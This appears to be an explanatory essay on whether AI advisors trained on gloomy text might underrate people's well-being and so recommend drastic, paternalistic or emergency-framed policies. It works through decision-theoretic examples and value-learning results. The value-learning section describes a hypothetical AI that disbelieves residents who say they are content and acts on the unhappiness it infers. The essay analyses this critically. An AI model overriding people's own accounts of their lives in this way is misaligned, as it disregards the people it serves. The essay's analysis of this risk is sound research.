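# Whether pessimistic beliefs about human lives push AI advisors toward crisis-driven recommendations

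## What the question asks and why a model might be pessimistic

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people now use them for advice. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe that people increasingly consult them about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. Companies and governments can also use them for advice. A model used this way is an AI advisor, and its recommendations depend partly on how good or bad it believes things already are. If its training text has left it with too dark a picture of people's lives, its advice may fit that picture better than their actual circumstances.

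Suppose a government worried about low well-being asks a model what to do. Surveys put the population's average life satisfaction at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the model's estimate is 5. An advisor who starts from 7 might suggest finding the groups who score far below average and trying out a few programmes with them. To an advisor who starts from 5, the average citizen is midway between the worst possible life and the best, so a rapid national programme to steer people away from the habits that supposedly make them miserable begins to look proportionate. The reasoning in the second case may be sound, but it starts from the wrong number.

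Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text (a corpus), much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which can continue a news report or a forum argument in the same style but has no consistent style of its own. In post-training, developers use example answers, people's ratings and written rules to turn the base model into a chat model, which behaves as an assistant.

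At some point in this process, the system acquires a world model, meaning what it in effect believes about how things are and what would follow from an action. The words "in effect" avoid a dispute about machine minds. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) uses "belief" in a functional sense, where a model believes something insofar as treating it as a believer helps explain and predict its behaviour. The belief at issue here is the baseline estimate, the model's estimate of how well people's lives are going if nobody changes anything.

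The same estimate matters in value learning, where an AI system infers what people want from what they say, write and do. If a woman says she is content, a system with a very low baseline estimate may attribute the remark to politeness or resignation, and act on the unhappiness it infers instead.

### What makes a recommendation crisis-driven

A crisis-driven recommendation is justified by how bad things are said to be, and it is drastic, paternalistic or framed as a response to an emergency. These features can have quite different causes, but they are easy to treat as one because they often occur together in politics.

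Drastic advice recommends changes that are large or hard to reverse, such as closing a region's main industry and moving the workers elsewhere. A model could give such advice if it has a low estimate of how good people's lives are now, because they would seem to have little to lose. A model that estimates their present lives correctly could also give it if it overestimates what the policy would achieve.

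Advice is paternalistic when it recommends overriding people's choices or judgements for their own good, such as by banning adults from gambling. The likely cause of such advice is a low opinion of people's judgement, which is different from a belief that their lives go badly. A model that believed people were poor and unlucky but sensible might recommend giving them cash and leaving them alone, which is hardly paternalistic at all.

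Emergency-framed advice presents a problem as too urgent for the usual deliberation, testing or consent. Urgency depends on how much harm delay would do. A country that has scored 5 for thirty years is doing badly, but its situation is no more urgent this month than last month. A model might also pick up emergency language from news reports as a stylistic habit, without believing there is a deadline.

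Pessimism can also be confused with caution. Pessimism is a directional bias, a consistent tilt of probability estimates toward bad outcomes (optimism tilts them toward good ones). Caution is a low action threshold, where the action threshold is how probable a harm must be before the advisor recommends acting on it. Two nurses, for example, might assess the same patient. One puts the chance of a heart attack at 20% and sends anyone above 10% to hospital. The other puts it at 5% and sends anyone above 2%, so both send the patient. If the true risk did not justify the trip, both have over-escalated, meaning they recommended a stronger response than the case warranted (over-triage, in medicine). Counting their referrals would not reveal which nurse misjudges risk and which is careful, and counting a model's alarming recommendations has the same limitation.

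### The argument in four links

The worry about pessimistic advisors comes down to four claims:

1. The text that models learn from is more negative than the lives it describes.
2. A model trained on that text absorbs a low baseline estimate.
3. The low estimate changes the model's advice, making it more crisis-driven.
4. Post-training does not cancel the effect.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If each were 75% likely to be true, independent of the others, the chance that all four are true would be about 32%.

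Training on gloomy text does not necessarily lead a model to a gloomy estimate of people's lives. Pretraining rewards prediction, so a model learns how tabloids write, but also how holiday blogs and statistical yearbooks write. It can produce a grim headline where one fits without holding a grim view of life, and its training data may well include the survey report that gives the figure of 7.

Still, training a model on tone can also instil beliefs. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions was written from a single belief about the self, such as "incapable" or "worthy". The models then chose replies expressing that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, on kinds of question that the training had left out.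 When the researchers presented the same sentences as another person's thoughts, or as examples on a therapy worksheet, between half and four-fifths of the effect remained, and the models' judgements about other people shifted along with their judgements about themselves. This gives some support to the idea that a model can absorb an outlook from text about somebody else. But the training was a small addition to a finished model, and every reaction in a set came from one belief. Mixing in a second belief weakened the effect, and a web corpus mixes many beliefs throughout.

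A model's beliefs may not affect its advice. In a thought experiment, Lopez-Sola and colleagues imagine two equally helpful models, one that takes human nature to be good and one that takes it to be selfish. Asked whether to give a second chance to someone who treated the user unfairly, the first may encourage forgiveness and the second caution. The available evidence on real advice is mixed. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice from 41 models, reports that models largely recommend the interventions they rate well. When asked for a specific type of intervention, however, they more often named options they had rated negatively, usually with conditions attached. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model accommodated the perspective of the person it was advising, and warns that attitudes elicited from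 a model in isolation may not carry over into natural conversation. If that holds generally, a model that rates the world as bleak on a questionnaire could still give optimistic advice to an optimistic minister.

Post-training could make a model's advice milder or its outlook darker. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) finds that chat models can be milder than people, suggesting that someone talk through a relationship problem where an online community tells them to leave. But in the one pair of models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared, the chat model had a darker view of the world than its base model, so post-training may itself make models more pessimistic.

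No published experiment appears to have tested how the tone of the training text affects a model's baseline estimate and, through it, the model's recommendations. Lopez-Sola and colleagues again come closest. They gave eight models a psychological questionnaire, found that the models rated the world less good and less safe than people do, and then tested how the models handled hazardous requests. But they did not ask for policy advice, and we can infer little from a refusal to help with a dangerous chemical about what a model would tell a government.

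### Bad news and cheerful words

Arguments that training text is gloomy usually start with the news. Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022), in *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, used language models to label 23 million headlines published by 47 popular American outlets from 2000 to 2019. Headlines grew more negative over the period, and faster after 2010. The share labeled fearful rose by 150%, and the share labeled angry by 104%. These emotion labels are weak evidence, since the models' labels matched human raters' on only 39% of headlines (the raters agreed with one another on 36%). The simpler positive and negative labels were more reliable, matching human raters' 75% of the time, compared with 80% agreement between humans.

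Readers' clicks give publishers a small incentive to write negative headlines. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 12,000 trials in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes to an average rate of 1.39%, so a negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 showings. Positive words were still slightly more common in the headlines, at 2.83% of all words against 2.62% for negative words.

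Negativity has a larger effect on sharing. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, studied 95,282 articles from the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *New York Post*, and estimated that negative articles drew 1.91 times as many shares on Facebook and Twitter. Shares affect what a model reads mainly by giving editors a reason to commission more negative articles, since sharing an article doesn't add another to the newspaper's archive. The appetite for bad news is also not universal. Khan (2019), in *Why does so much news seem negative?*, reports an experiment in which the political scientist Stuart Soroka and his colleagues measured heart rate and sweat in 1,156 people in 17 countries as they watched BBC reports. People reacted more strongly to negative stories on average, but about two in five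 showed no such tendency or reacted more strongly to positive ones.

Two large studies give seemingly irreconcilable estimates of how much news is negative. Knutson, Hsu and colleagues (*News source bias and sentiment on social media*, 2024) scored nearly 30 million Twitter posts by 182 American news sources and found negative content in 46.55% of them and positive content in 25.90%. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, 2025) examined 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries and found that about 12.6% were negative. They also found that negative posts drew about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments, which appears to conflict with the results on clicks and shares.

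Much of the gap probably comes from how each team defined negative content. Knutson and colleagues scored emotive words and counted even mild ones, so their examples of negative content include a post about a drug regulator planning stricter guidelines for vaccines. Their figure falls to 20.71% when only strongly negative posts count. They also included sources from the partisan fringes, which posted more of the strongly negative material. Talaga and colleagues trained software to give each post a single label, negative or not. Tone also varies by subject. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) finds most news articles about science positive in tone, while *Monitoring Canada’s Health Care Polycrisis Through News Headline Analysis* finds headlines on Canadian health care generally negative between 2020 and 2025. For an advisor on well-being,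 the tone of writing about well-being may matter more than the average tone of all writing.

News is also only part of what people write, and ordinary language tends to be positive. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) gathered the most frequently used words from 24 corpora in ten languages, including books, Twitter, song lyrics, web pages and the *New York Times*. They paid native speakers for about five million ratings of these words, on a scale from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest). In every corpus the median word scored above the neutral 5, and the pattern held for both common and rarer words. The bias is modest, with fitted averages for the most common words ranging from about 5.2 in Chinese books to 6.1 on Spanish web pages.

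Individual words are a crude guide to what a text claims. For example, "She no longer had friends or love" contains two happy nouns. Dodds and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not mean every text skews positive. But it counts against the assumption that any model trained on human writing must have learned from mostly negative text. Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* (2024), a summary of the Twitter study, reports that individual users tend to post more positive than negative content, which also counts against that assumption.

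Developers also choose what goes into the corpus. A common ingredient is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's collection of over 300 billion web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), its most frequent domains include Blogspot, Wikipedia, WordPress and eBay. It leaves out pages that require a login, including a lot of social media, and developers generally use filtered versions that drop material such as forums full of hate speech. Some of the angriest writing on the internet therefore doesn't reach the model through Common Crawl, though developers add other sources too.

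Even an exact measurement of the corpus's tone would not show how that tone compares with people's actual lives. Dodds and colleagues note that word happiness on Twitter correlates strongly with Gallup's well-being polls across American states and cities, but this finding only concerns how places compare with each other. A corpus could rank every city correctly and still make all of them seem two points worse off than they are, or two points better. We therefore can't infer from the studies of headlines or words whether a training corpus is, on balance, too negative or too positive.

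## Decision theory: when a low estimate of people's lives favours drastic policy

A model that underestimates people's baseline well-being will not necessarily give more drastic advice. An advisor that maximises expected well-being (the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability) looks for the policy that improves people's lives the most, and a policy may improve them by the same amount wherever they start. If one programme adds 0.3 points to average life satisfaction and another adds 0.5, the second is better by 0.2 points whether the country starts at 7 or at 5.

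Let b be the baseline estimate, and let x and y be the expected changes from two policies. The advisor compares b + x with b + y, so b cancels out. An advisor could rate everyone's life two points too low and still rank such policies correctly. Under utilitarianism, the moral view that ranks outcomes by total well-being, the baseline always cancels out in this way. The philosopher Derek Parfit noted in *Equality or Priority?* (1991) that utilitarians judge the importance of a benefit only by its size, regardless of how well off the recipient already is.

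A low estimate of the baseline b can therefore change the advice only when b does not cancel out. This happens when a policy's effect depends on where people start, or when the advisor values the same gain differently at different levels.

### Policies that replace what people have

In the earlier example of an imagined country, average life satisfaction is 7, but the model estimates it at 5. The government has two options. A modest programme, such as better treatment for depression in local clinics, would add 0.3 points to the current average, whatever it is. An overhaul would replace the country's institutions, so the result would depend on how well the new ones work, not on how good life was before. It has an equal chance of bringing the average to 8 or to 4, for an expected result of 6.

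The modest programme has the higher expected value at the true baseline of 7 (7.3 against 6), but the overhaul has the higher expected value at the believed baseline of 5 (6 against 5.3). The advice switches at a baseline of 5.7, where both options have an expected value of 6.

An advisor who assumes the citizens are at 5 sees the overhaul as an even chance of gaining three points or losing one. The citizens are actually at 7, so they face an even chance of gaining one point or losing three. If the government took the advice, the citizens would end up 1.3 points worse off on average than under the modest programme.

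The advisor can make this mistake without reasoning badly, and we would not catch it with either of two standard ways of judging choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) distinguishes judging a choice by its actual outcome (factualism) from judging it by its possible outcomes and their probabilities (probabilism). If the overhaul happens to succeed, it counts as a good choice under factualism, even though it was a terrible bet. It also counts as a good choice under probabilism if we use the advisor's own probabilities. The mistake is in the estimate of 5, so we would have to check that estimate.

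An advisor should also allow for the chance that its estimate is wrong. Suppose it thinks the average is either 5 or 7. It should recommend the overhaul only if it is more than 65% confident in 5, since its expected baseline is then below 5.7. Even at 80% confidence, it would do better to ask for a survey first. Recommending the overhaul immediately gives an expected average of 6. With a survey, the advisor has an 80% chance of learning that the overhaul is better (6) and a 20% chance of learning that the modest programme is (7.3), for an expected average of 6.26. Across a whole population, that gain of about a quarter of a point is worth far more than a survey costs.

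Few real policies replace everything, which limits how far the example applies. A reform of the benefits system leaves most people's friends, families and health roughly as they were. If a share k of the old conditions carries over, the overhaul's expected result becomes k × b + (1 − k) × 6. With a believed baseline of 5, this equals 6 − k, so the overhaul beats the modest programme's 5.3 only if less than 70% of the old conditions carry over. For most policies, a mistaken baseline therefore mostly cancels out of the comparison. It matters more for decisions such as resettling a town or abolishing an institution, and perhaps most in personal advice. Someone who leaves a marriage or emigrates replaces a large part of their life at once, so an advisor that underrates their current life will be too quick to recommend leaving.

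A low starting point can also make modest help more effective. Parfit remarks that people who are badly off are likely to be easier to help, which gives even utilitarians a reason to attend to them. Suppose the modest programme closes a tenth of the gap between people's current level and 10. It still adds 0.3 points at 7, but it adds 0.5 at 5. The overhaul is still better at 5, with 6 points against 5.5, and the level below which it is better falls only slightly, from 5.7 to about 5.6. The modest programme would have to add more than one point at 5 to be the better choice.

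### Giving priority to the worse off

An advisor can also care directly about people's levels of well-being. Parfit's lecture drew philosophers' attention to the view, now called prioritarianism, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The usual version applies a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, to each person's well-being and then adds up the results. The square root rises by 1 when well-being goes from 1 to 4, and by 1 again when it goes from 4 to 9, so a gain of three points near the bottom counts as much as a gain of five points higher up.

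How much priority the worse off receive depends on the function. Parfit discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a family can move to the city, where a sick child can get treatment, or to a suburb that suits the healthy child better. Parfit puts the healthy child's well-being at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the sick child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. Total well-being is higher in the suburb, at 34 against 30. The sum of the square roots is also higher there, at 8.00 against 7.63. With a function that bends more sharply, such as −1 divided by well-being, the total is slightly higher in the city. Two advisors could therefore both give priority to the worse off and still disagree about where this family should live.

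With square roots, the pessimistic advisor's mistake has two opposing effects. Suppose the government can give everyone a sure gain of 0.5 points, but doing so causes a fixed loss of 0.10 in square-root units. (The loss might be help that the same money would have bought for people in another country, whose lives the model estimates correctly.) As a separate choice, the government can take a gamble with equal chances of gaining 2 points or losing 1.7.

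| Option | From 7 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain of 0.5, at a cost of 0.10 | Worth 0.093: reject | Worth 0.109: accept |
| Even gamble of +2 or −1.7 | Average root rises from 2.646 to 2.651: accept | Average root falls from 2.236 to 2.231: reject |

At 5, the advisor is more willing to give something up for a safe improvement and less willing to gamble. The square root function rises more steeply at low levels, so a gain is worth more there. It also curves more sharply, so a loss does disproportionate harm. The margins are small because these figures are close to the point where the advice changes, but the directions are typical of this kind of function. Pessimism about people's lives can therefore make an advisor both more interventionist and more risk-averse.

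Giving priority to the worse off makes only a small difference to the choice between the modest programme and the overhaul. The overhaul's possible results of 8 and 4 have an average square root of 2.414, compared with 2.302 for the modest programme's 5.3. The advisor who puts the baseline at 5 therefore still prefers the overhaul. The baseline at which the advice switches drops from 5.7 to about 5.5.

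A uniform error also affects how much the advisor would take from some people to give to others. Suppose two groups are really at 9 and 4. With square roots, a small gain to people at 4 counts for 1.5 times as much as the same gain to people at 9. If the model places both groups two points too low, at 7 and 2, the ratio rises to about 1.9. The advisor will then accept more wasteful transfers from the better-off group, even though it has the gap between them right.

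Egalitarians would react differently, because they care about how people compare with one another. If they measure inequality by the gaps between people, taking two points off everyone leaves inequality unchanged. Parfit explains the contrast by comparing well-being to altitude. People high up a mountain find it harder to breathe because the air is thin there, and they would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down. Prioritarians likewise give extra weight to people who are badly off in absolute terms, however well off others are. A model that had learned from its training text which cities are happier than others, but placed all of them too low, would mislead a prioritarian more than an egalitarian of this kind.

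Prioritarian advice also depends on what zero means. *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich, 2015) points out that the standard family of priority functions, which includes the square root, requires a ratio scale for well-being. On a ratio scale, zero is a real starting point, as it is for weight. Life-satisfaction surveys don't guarantee this. If we number the same answers from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, the levels of 7 and 5 become 8 and 6, and the advisor, who had turned down the gamble at the lower level, now accepts it at both, even though nobody's life has changed.

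The advisor's caution also depends on how it combines priority for the worse off with risk. The table uses ex post prioritarianism, which takes the square root of each possible outcome and then averages the results. Ex ante prioritarianism averages each person's possible outcomes first and then takes the square root. The gamble raises expected well-being by 0.15 points, so an ex ante advisor accepts it whether it estimates well-being at 7 or 5.

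The ex ante and ex post approaches each have an awkward consequence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Carlie gets 80 and Dave 20 or the other way round, while a safe plan gives both of them 50. Each expects 50 under either plan, so the ex ante advisor is indifferent, even though the coin toss is certain to leave one of them badly off. The ex post advisor prefers the safe plan, and would still prefer it if it gave both people slightly less than 50, even though that is a worse prospect for each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that no prioritarian rule can avoid both problems. Telling a model to give priority to the worse off therefore does not settle whether pessimism makes it cautious.

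### Targets and reference points

Governments often set targets, and a target can make a pessimistic advisor reckless. Suppose that the only thing that counts is whether average life satisfaction reaches 6, and that the government can take an even gamble of gaining or losing 1.5 points, which leaves expected well-being unchanged. If the advisor believes the average is 5, the gamble leads to 6.5 or 3.5, and a 50% chance of reaching the target looks attractive because doing nothing is certain to miss it. An advisor who believes the average is 7 would expect the gamble to lead to 8.5 or 5.5, and would see it as risking a target the government has already met.

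Such an advisor would also accept far worse bets. Starting from 5, it would prefer a plan with a 10% chance of reaching 6 and a 90% chance of falling to 1 over the modest programme, which is certain to reach 5.3. It considers 1 no worse than 5.3 because both miss the target.

Sufficientarians, who think it matters especially whether people have enough, usually avoid this result. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the ranking first applies a function like the square root to everyone's well-being, ignoring anything above the threshold. Shortfalls still count according to their size. With a threshold of 6, staying at 5 scores 2.236. The gamble averages 2.160, because 6.5 counts only as 6 while 3.5 counts in full. A sufficientarian advisor who averages the scores of the possible outcomes therefore turns down the gamble.

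But this version creates a different problem for a pessimistic advisor, because it gives people below the threshold absolute priority over people above it. Suppose a policy takes one point each from people at 9 and gives a tenth of a point each to the same number of people at 7. Both groups stay above the threshold of 6, so an accurate advisor compares the total gains and losses and rejects the policy, because the losses are ten times the gains. An advisor that underestimates everyone by two points places the groups at 7 and 5. It concludes that the policy is morally required, because any gain to people below 6 outweighs the losses of people who would still be at 6 or above.

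People show a milder form of this behaviour. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks to avoid losses. For example, most people would rather have 3,000 for certain than an 80% chance of 4,000, but would rather face an 80% chance of losing 4,000 than lose 3,000 for certain. The evidence for this pattern is strong. Researchers repeated the original tests with 4,098 people in 19 countries (*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, 2020). The results replicated for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker than before. Twelve of the 13 contrasts the theory predicts also replicated.

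If an advisor judges outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, that point determines whether pessimism affects its choice. Suppose the pain of a loss grows with the square root of its size, and the reference point is 7, perhaps because a neighbouring country is at 7. An advisor that believes people are at 5 sees a loss of 2, which scores −1.41. An even chance of gaining or losing 1.5 points would leave a loss of 0.5 or 3.5, with an average score of −1.29, so the advisor takes the gamble. If the reference point is instead people's present level, the same gamble is an even chance of a gain or a loss of 1.5. An advisor that minds losses more than it enjoys equal gains will then refuse it, whether it thinks the present level is 7 or 5.

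Prospect theory describes how people choose, not how they should, and whether language models share this attitude to gains and losses has to be measured. But the example shows that believing people's lives are bad can encourage risk-taking as well as caution. As the baseline falls, a prioritarian who averages the square roots of people's wellbeing becomes more cautious, while an advisor who measures shortfalls from a fixed reference point becomes more willing to gamble.

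Political scientists call a similar problem "gambling for resurrection". Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analysed the difficulty of holding heads of state to their constituents' wishes in foreign interventions, where leaders usually know much more than the public. The phrase describes a leader who expects to lose office if a failing war ends now. A heavier defeat would also mean losing office, so fighting on for an unlikely victory may look worthwhile to the leader even when the public would be better off with peace. A language model has no office to lose, but it may advise someone who does. For example, a minister who must resign unless life satisfaction reaches 6 could ask the model for a plan to reach it, and that target would make extreme bets look sensible.

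### Why a low level is not an emergency

This example tests whether a low baseline supports emergency-framed advice. It covers ten years and leaves out the modest programme. The government can either carry out the overhaul now, which it can't undo, or spend a year on a study that reveals whether the overhaul would bring people's life satisfaction to 8 or to 4, and go ahead only if the answer is 8. The totals below add up expected life satisfaction over the ten years.

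| Plan | From 5 | From 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Overhaul now | 60 | 60 |
| Study for a year, then decide | 63.5 | 74.5 |
| Never overhaul | 50 | 70 |

If people start at 5, the overhaul now gives ten years at an expected 6, a total of 60. Waiting for the study gives one year at 5, then nine years at 8 if the result is good or at 5 if it is bad. Those nine years average an expected 6.5, which brings the total to 63.5. So an advisor who believes that people are at 5 should want to intervene, but should want the study first.

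Economists call the benefit of waiting for information before an irreversible decision quasi-option value. The OECD manual *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best immediate commitment. At 5 this is 3.5 (63.5 − 60), and at 7 it is 4.5 (74.5 − 70). The manual's example is a forest that a country could clear for farming. If the country waits and the forest turns out to hold valuable genetic information, keeping it is worth 320 and clearing it is worth 140. If the information is worth little, keeping the forest is worth only 60, but clearing it is still worth 140. Clearing the forest at once would give up the chance to choose after learning which case is true.

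In the overhaul example, the study also protects against the advisor's mistake about the baseline. After the study, an advisor who believes 5 and one who correctly believes 7 will recommend the same thing, because 8 is better than both figures and 4 is worse than both. Testing a drastic policy can therefore make a pessimistic advisor safer even if nobody notices its pessimism.

The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the uncertainty. Starting from 5, waiting for a study that was certain to be uninformative and then going ahead would yield 59, one point less than acting now. The value of waiting also depends on the overhaul being irreversible. If the government could try it for a year and fully undo it after a failure, a trial starting from 5 would yield 64.5, slightly more than the study. Starting from 7, the study would still be better, yielding 74.5 to the trial's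 73.5. A pessimistic advisor might therefore reasonably prefer a quick trial to a study, provided that the policy can be fully undone.

Acting now is better than waiting for the study if the opportunity is about to close. Someone who rates people's lives at 5 and must choose between overhauling today and never overhauling would expect 60 points with the overhaul and 50 without it. At a rating of 7, the same deadline would also rule out the study, but never overhauling would be the better choice, by 70 points to 60. Acting now can also be better if things get worse during the delay. If a year's wait did permanent damage of 0.4 points in each of the nine remaining years, the total loss would be 3.6 points, just over the 3.5 that the study is worth at a rating of 5. The OECD manual makes a similar point about climate change. Waiting for better science may avoid wasted spending on emissions control,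 but if warming is real, the damage grows while governments wait. A claim that a country faces an emergency should therefore come with evidence of a deadline or a decline, which a low score does not provide.

If the baseline is very low, however, at about 4.4 or below, acting now beats the study even without a deadline. A failed overhaul would leave people at 4, so they would have little to lose, and the study would make them wait a year while protecting them from hardly anything. An extremely pessimistic model could therefore favour immediate action purely because its estimate of people's lives is so low. Mistaking a 7 for a 5 is too small an error to have this effect here.

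The value of waiting varies widely in practice. The OECD manual describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than correctly estimating ordinary values, such as the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa implied that losing a year's chance to learn would cost them more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The sample was small, and lakes and forests are very different from social programmes. An advisor would have to estimate the value of waiting for each policy.

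### When the model is also gloomy about the remedy

The advisor in these examples is pessimistic about people's lives but perfectly accurate about the overhaul. This combination is odd, because gloomy text describes failed reforms as well as unhappy people. A model that learned from such text to expect the worst about the present might also expect the worst about the overhaul.

Suppose the model also lowers its estimates of the overhaul's results by the same two points, so that success brings people to 6 and failure to 2. The overhaul's expected result is now 4, compared with 5.3 for the modest programme and 5 for doing nothing. The modest programme leads the overhaul by 1.3 points, as it did for an advisor with accurate beliefs (7.3 against 6), because pessimism that applies equally to the present and to the remedy does not change the difference between the options.

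More generally, suppose the model underrates people's present lives by d points and the overhaul's results by r points. It will recommend the overhaul when 6 − r is greater than 7 − d + 0.3, which is when d exceeds r by more than 1.3. For example, a model that underrates the present by 2 points will recommend the overhaul only if it underrates the results by less than 0.7.

The model might instead assign a low probability to success. If success still means 8 and failure 4, an advisor that rates people's lives at 5 will choose the overhaul when its chance of success is above 32.5%. At 7, the overhaul would need a chance above 82.5%. Underestimating people's lives by two points therefore lowers the required chance by 50 percentage points, but a model that gave large reforms a one-in-four chance of working would still reject the overhaul.

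Pessimism about small measures has the opposite effect. A model that believed local clinics would achieve nothing would compare the overhaul with an unchanged 5. To favour the overhaul, it would need to underrate the present by only one point more than it underrated the overhaul's results. Political writing often combines these beliefs. A revolutionary pamphlet may describe life under the current system as unbearable, dismiss gradual reform as useless and promise that a new system will work. A model that absorbed this outlook would be more likely to recommend drastic policies than one that had learned from reports of failed revolutions, even if both gave the same answer when asked how people's lives are going now. To predict a model's advice, we would also need to know what it expects large and small reforms to achieve.

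## Value learning theory: when a low estimate leads an AI to override what people say

A survey can correct an AI advisor's mistaken estimate of how well people's lives are going only if the advisor believes the answers. In value learning, the AI weighs what people say and do against what it already believes. The lower its initial estimate, the more it will favour explanations of a positive answer that assume the person's life is going badly. Under some assumptions, it will keep favouring these explanations no matter how many people say they are content.

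### How an AI can disbelieve a hundred satisfied people

Suppose an AI estimates a town's average life satisfaction at 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is about 95% sure the true average is between 4 and 6. It then hears from 100 residents, whose answers average 7. Each answer differs from the true average by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, here gives a weighted average of the old estimate and the survey result. Each gets a weight of 1 divided by its variance (the square of the standard deviation). The old estimate has a variance of 0.25, so its weight is 4. Averaging 100 independent answers cuts their variance from 1 to 0.01, so the survey's weight is 100. The new estimate is (4 × 5 + 100 × 7) / 104, or about 6.9, so the AI's low initial estimate has little effect.

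Now suppose the AI suspects that all the residents' answers are off by the same amount, perhaps because people there are embarrassed to admit they're unhappy. It doesn't know the size or direction of this shared error, so it assigns the error a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The survey result now has a variance of 4.01 and a weight of only 0.25, so the estimate rises only from 5 to 5.1. Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, so the estimate would still be 5.1 if a million people answered.

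The AI overrides the residents because it is confident in its low prior estimate and also doubts that their answers could show it to be wrong. Neither the low prior nor the suspicion would be enough alone. With the same suspicion, an AI that started at 7 would stay at 7, and one that started at 5 but was less sure, with a standard deviation of 2, would move to 6.

The AI also infers that the residents overstate their satisfaction by about 1.9 points, through dishonesty or poor self-knowledge, because they report 7 and it believes the true figure is 5.1. If it assumes that people elsewhere do the same, the error also affects its estimates for other places. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 7 for a second town, with a standard deviation of 2, and 100 residents there also report 7. The AI will lower its estimate for that town to 5.2, even though its initial estimate was not pessimistic and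 the residents' reports matched it.

Evidence that doesn't share the suspected error is much more useful than extra questionnaires. If the AI found one other measure that gave 7, with an independent error of 0.5, its estimate for the first town would rise from 5.1 to 6.0. Reports from friends or records of people's health might work, though each has its own biases.

### When people adapt to hardship

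An AI is sometimes right to suspect that many people share the same error. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people who live with lasting hardship or injustice often scale down what they want to what they can get. Philosophers call these reduced wants adaptive preferences. In a 1944 survey near Calcutta that Sen uses as an example, many widowers but very few widows described their health as poor. An AI that took these answers at face value would prioritize medical care for the widowers, although the widows were generally more deprived.

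The example is persuasive because there was other evidence that widows were worse off. In the town, the AI's only reason to doubt the residents is that their answers are higher than it expected. If it calls their satisfaction adaptive on that basis, it is using its low estimate as evidence that the estimate is correct.

Calling the widow's preferences adaptive can mean that she feels worse than she says, which better measurement could test, or that she may feel fine but lacks something she is entitled to, such as medical care. Nussbaum proposes judging policies by what people are able to do and be. No survey of feelings could refute that proposal, because it is about what we ought to measure. It also limits paternalism, since Nussbaum wants governments to secure opportunities that adults remain free to turn down. An AI could therefore accept that the widow's preferences are adaptive, offer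 her a doctor, and still respect her decision if she refuses.

### Why choices do not settle it either

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Choices may seem more reliable than words, but if the residents could leave the town and don't, that alone doesn't show that they like it there.

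One model describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores how good each action is for the person in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, which is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the rewards are.

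A resident who turns down a job elsewhere may prefer the town and be choosing well, or she may be unhappy there but afraid of change. She may even want nothing at all and act purely from habit. Each account can fit everything she does, including what she says about herself, because speaking is also an action. Watching her for longer won't show which is true, because the proof assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

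Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the simplest explanations include useless ones, such as that a person always wants to do exactly what she is doing. Each sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which she wants the reverse of everything and always chooses the option she wants least. Creating the opposite takes only two minus signs, one in front of the reward function and one in the planner, and the predicted behaviour stays the same.

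These results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. The further claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the useless ones is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. For example, people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about which choices are rational.

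Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions that it cannot get from observation alone. These are assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and often agree. A low baseline estimate can work similarly, by making explanations in which the resident is unhappy and mistaken more probable before she has done anything. The theorem doesn't imply that these explanations are as good as the others, but it does mean that developers have to check the assumptions directly, because an AI could fit people's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what they want.

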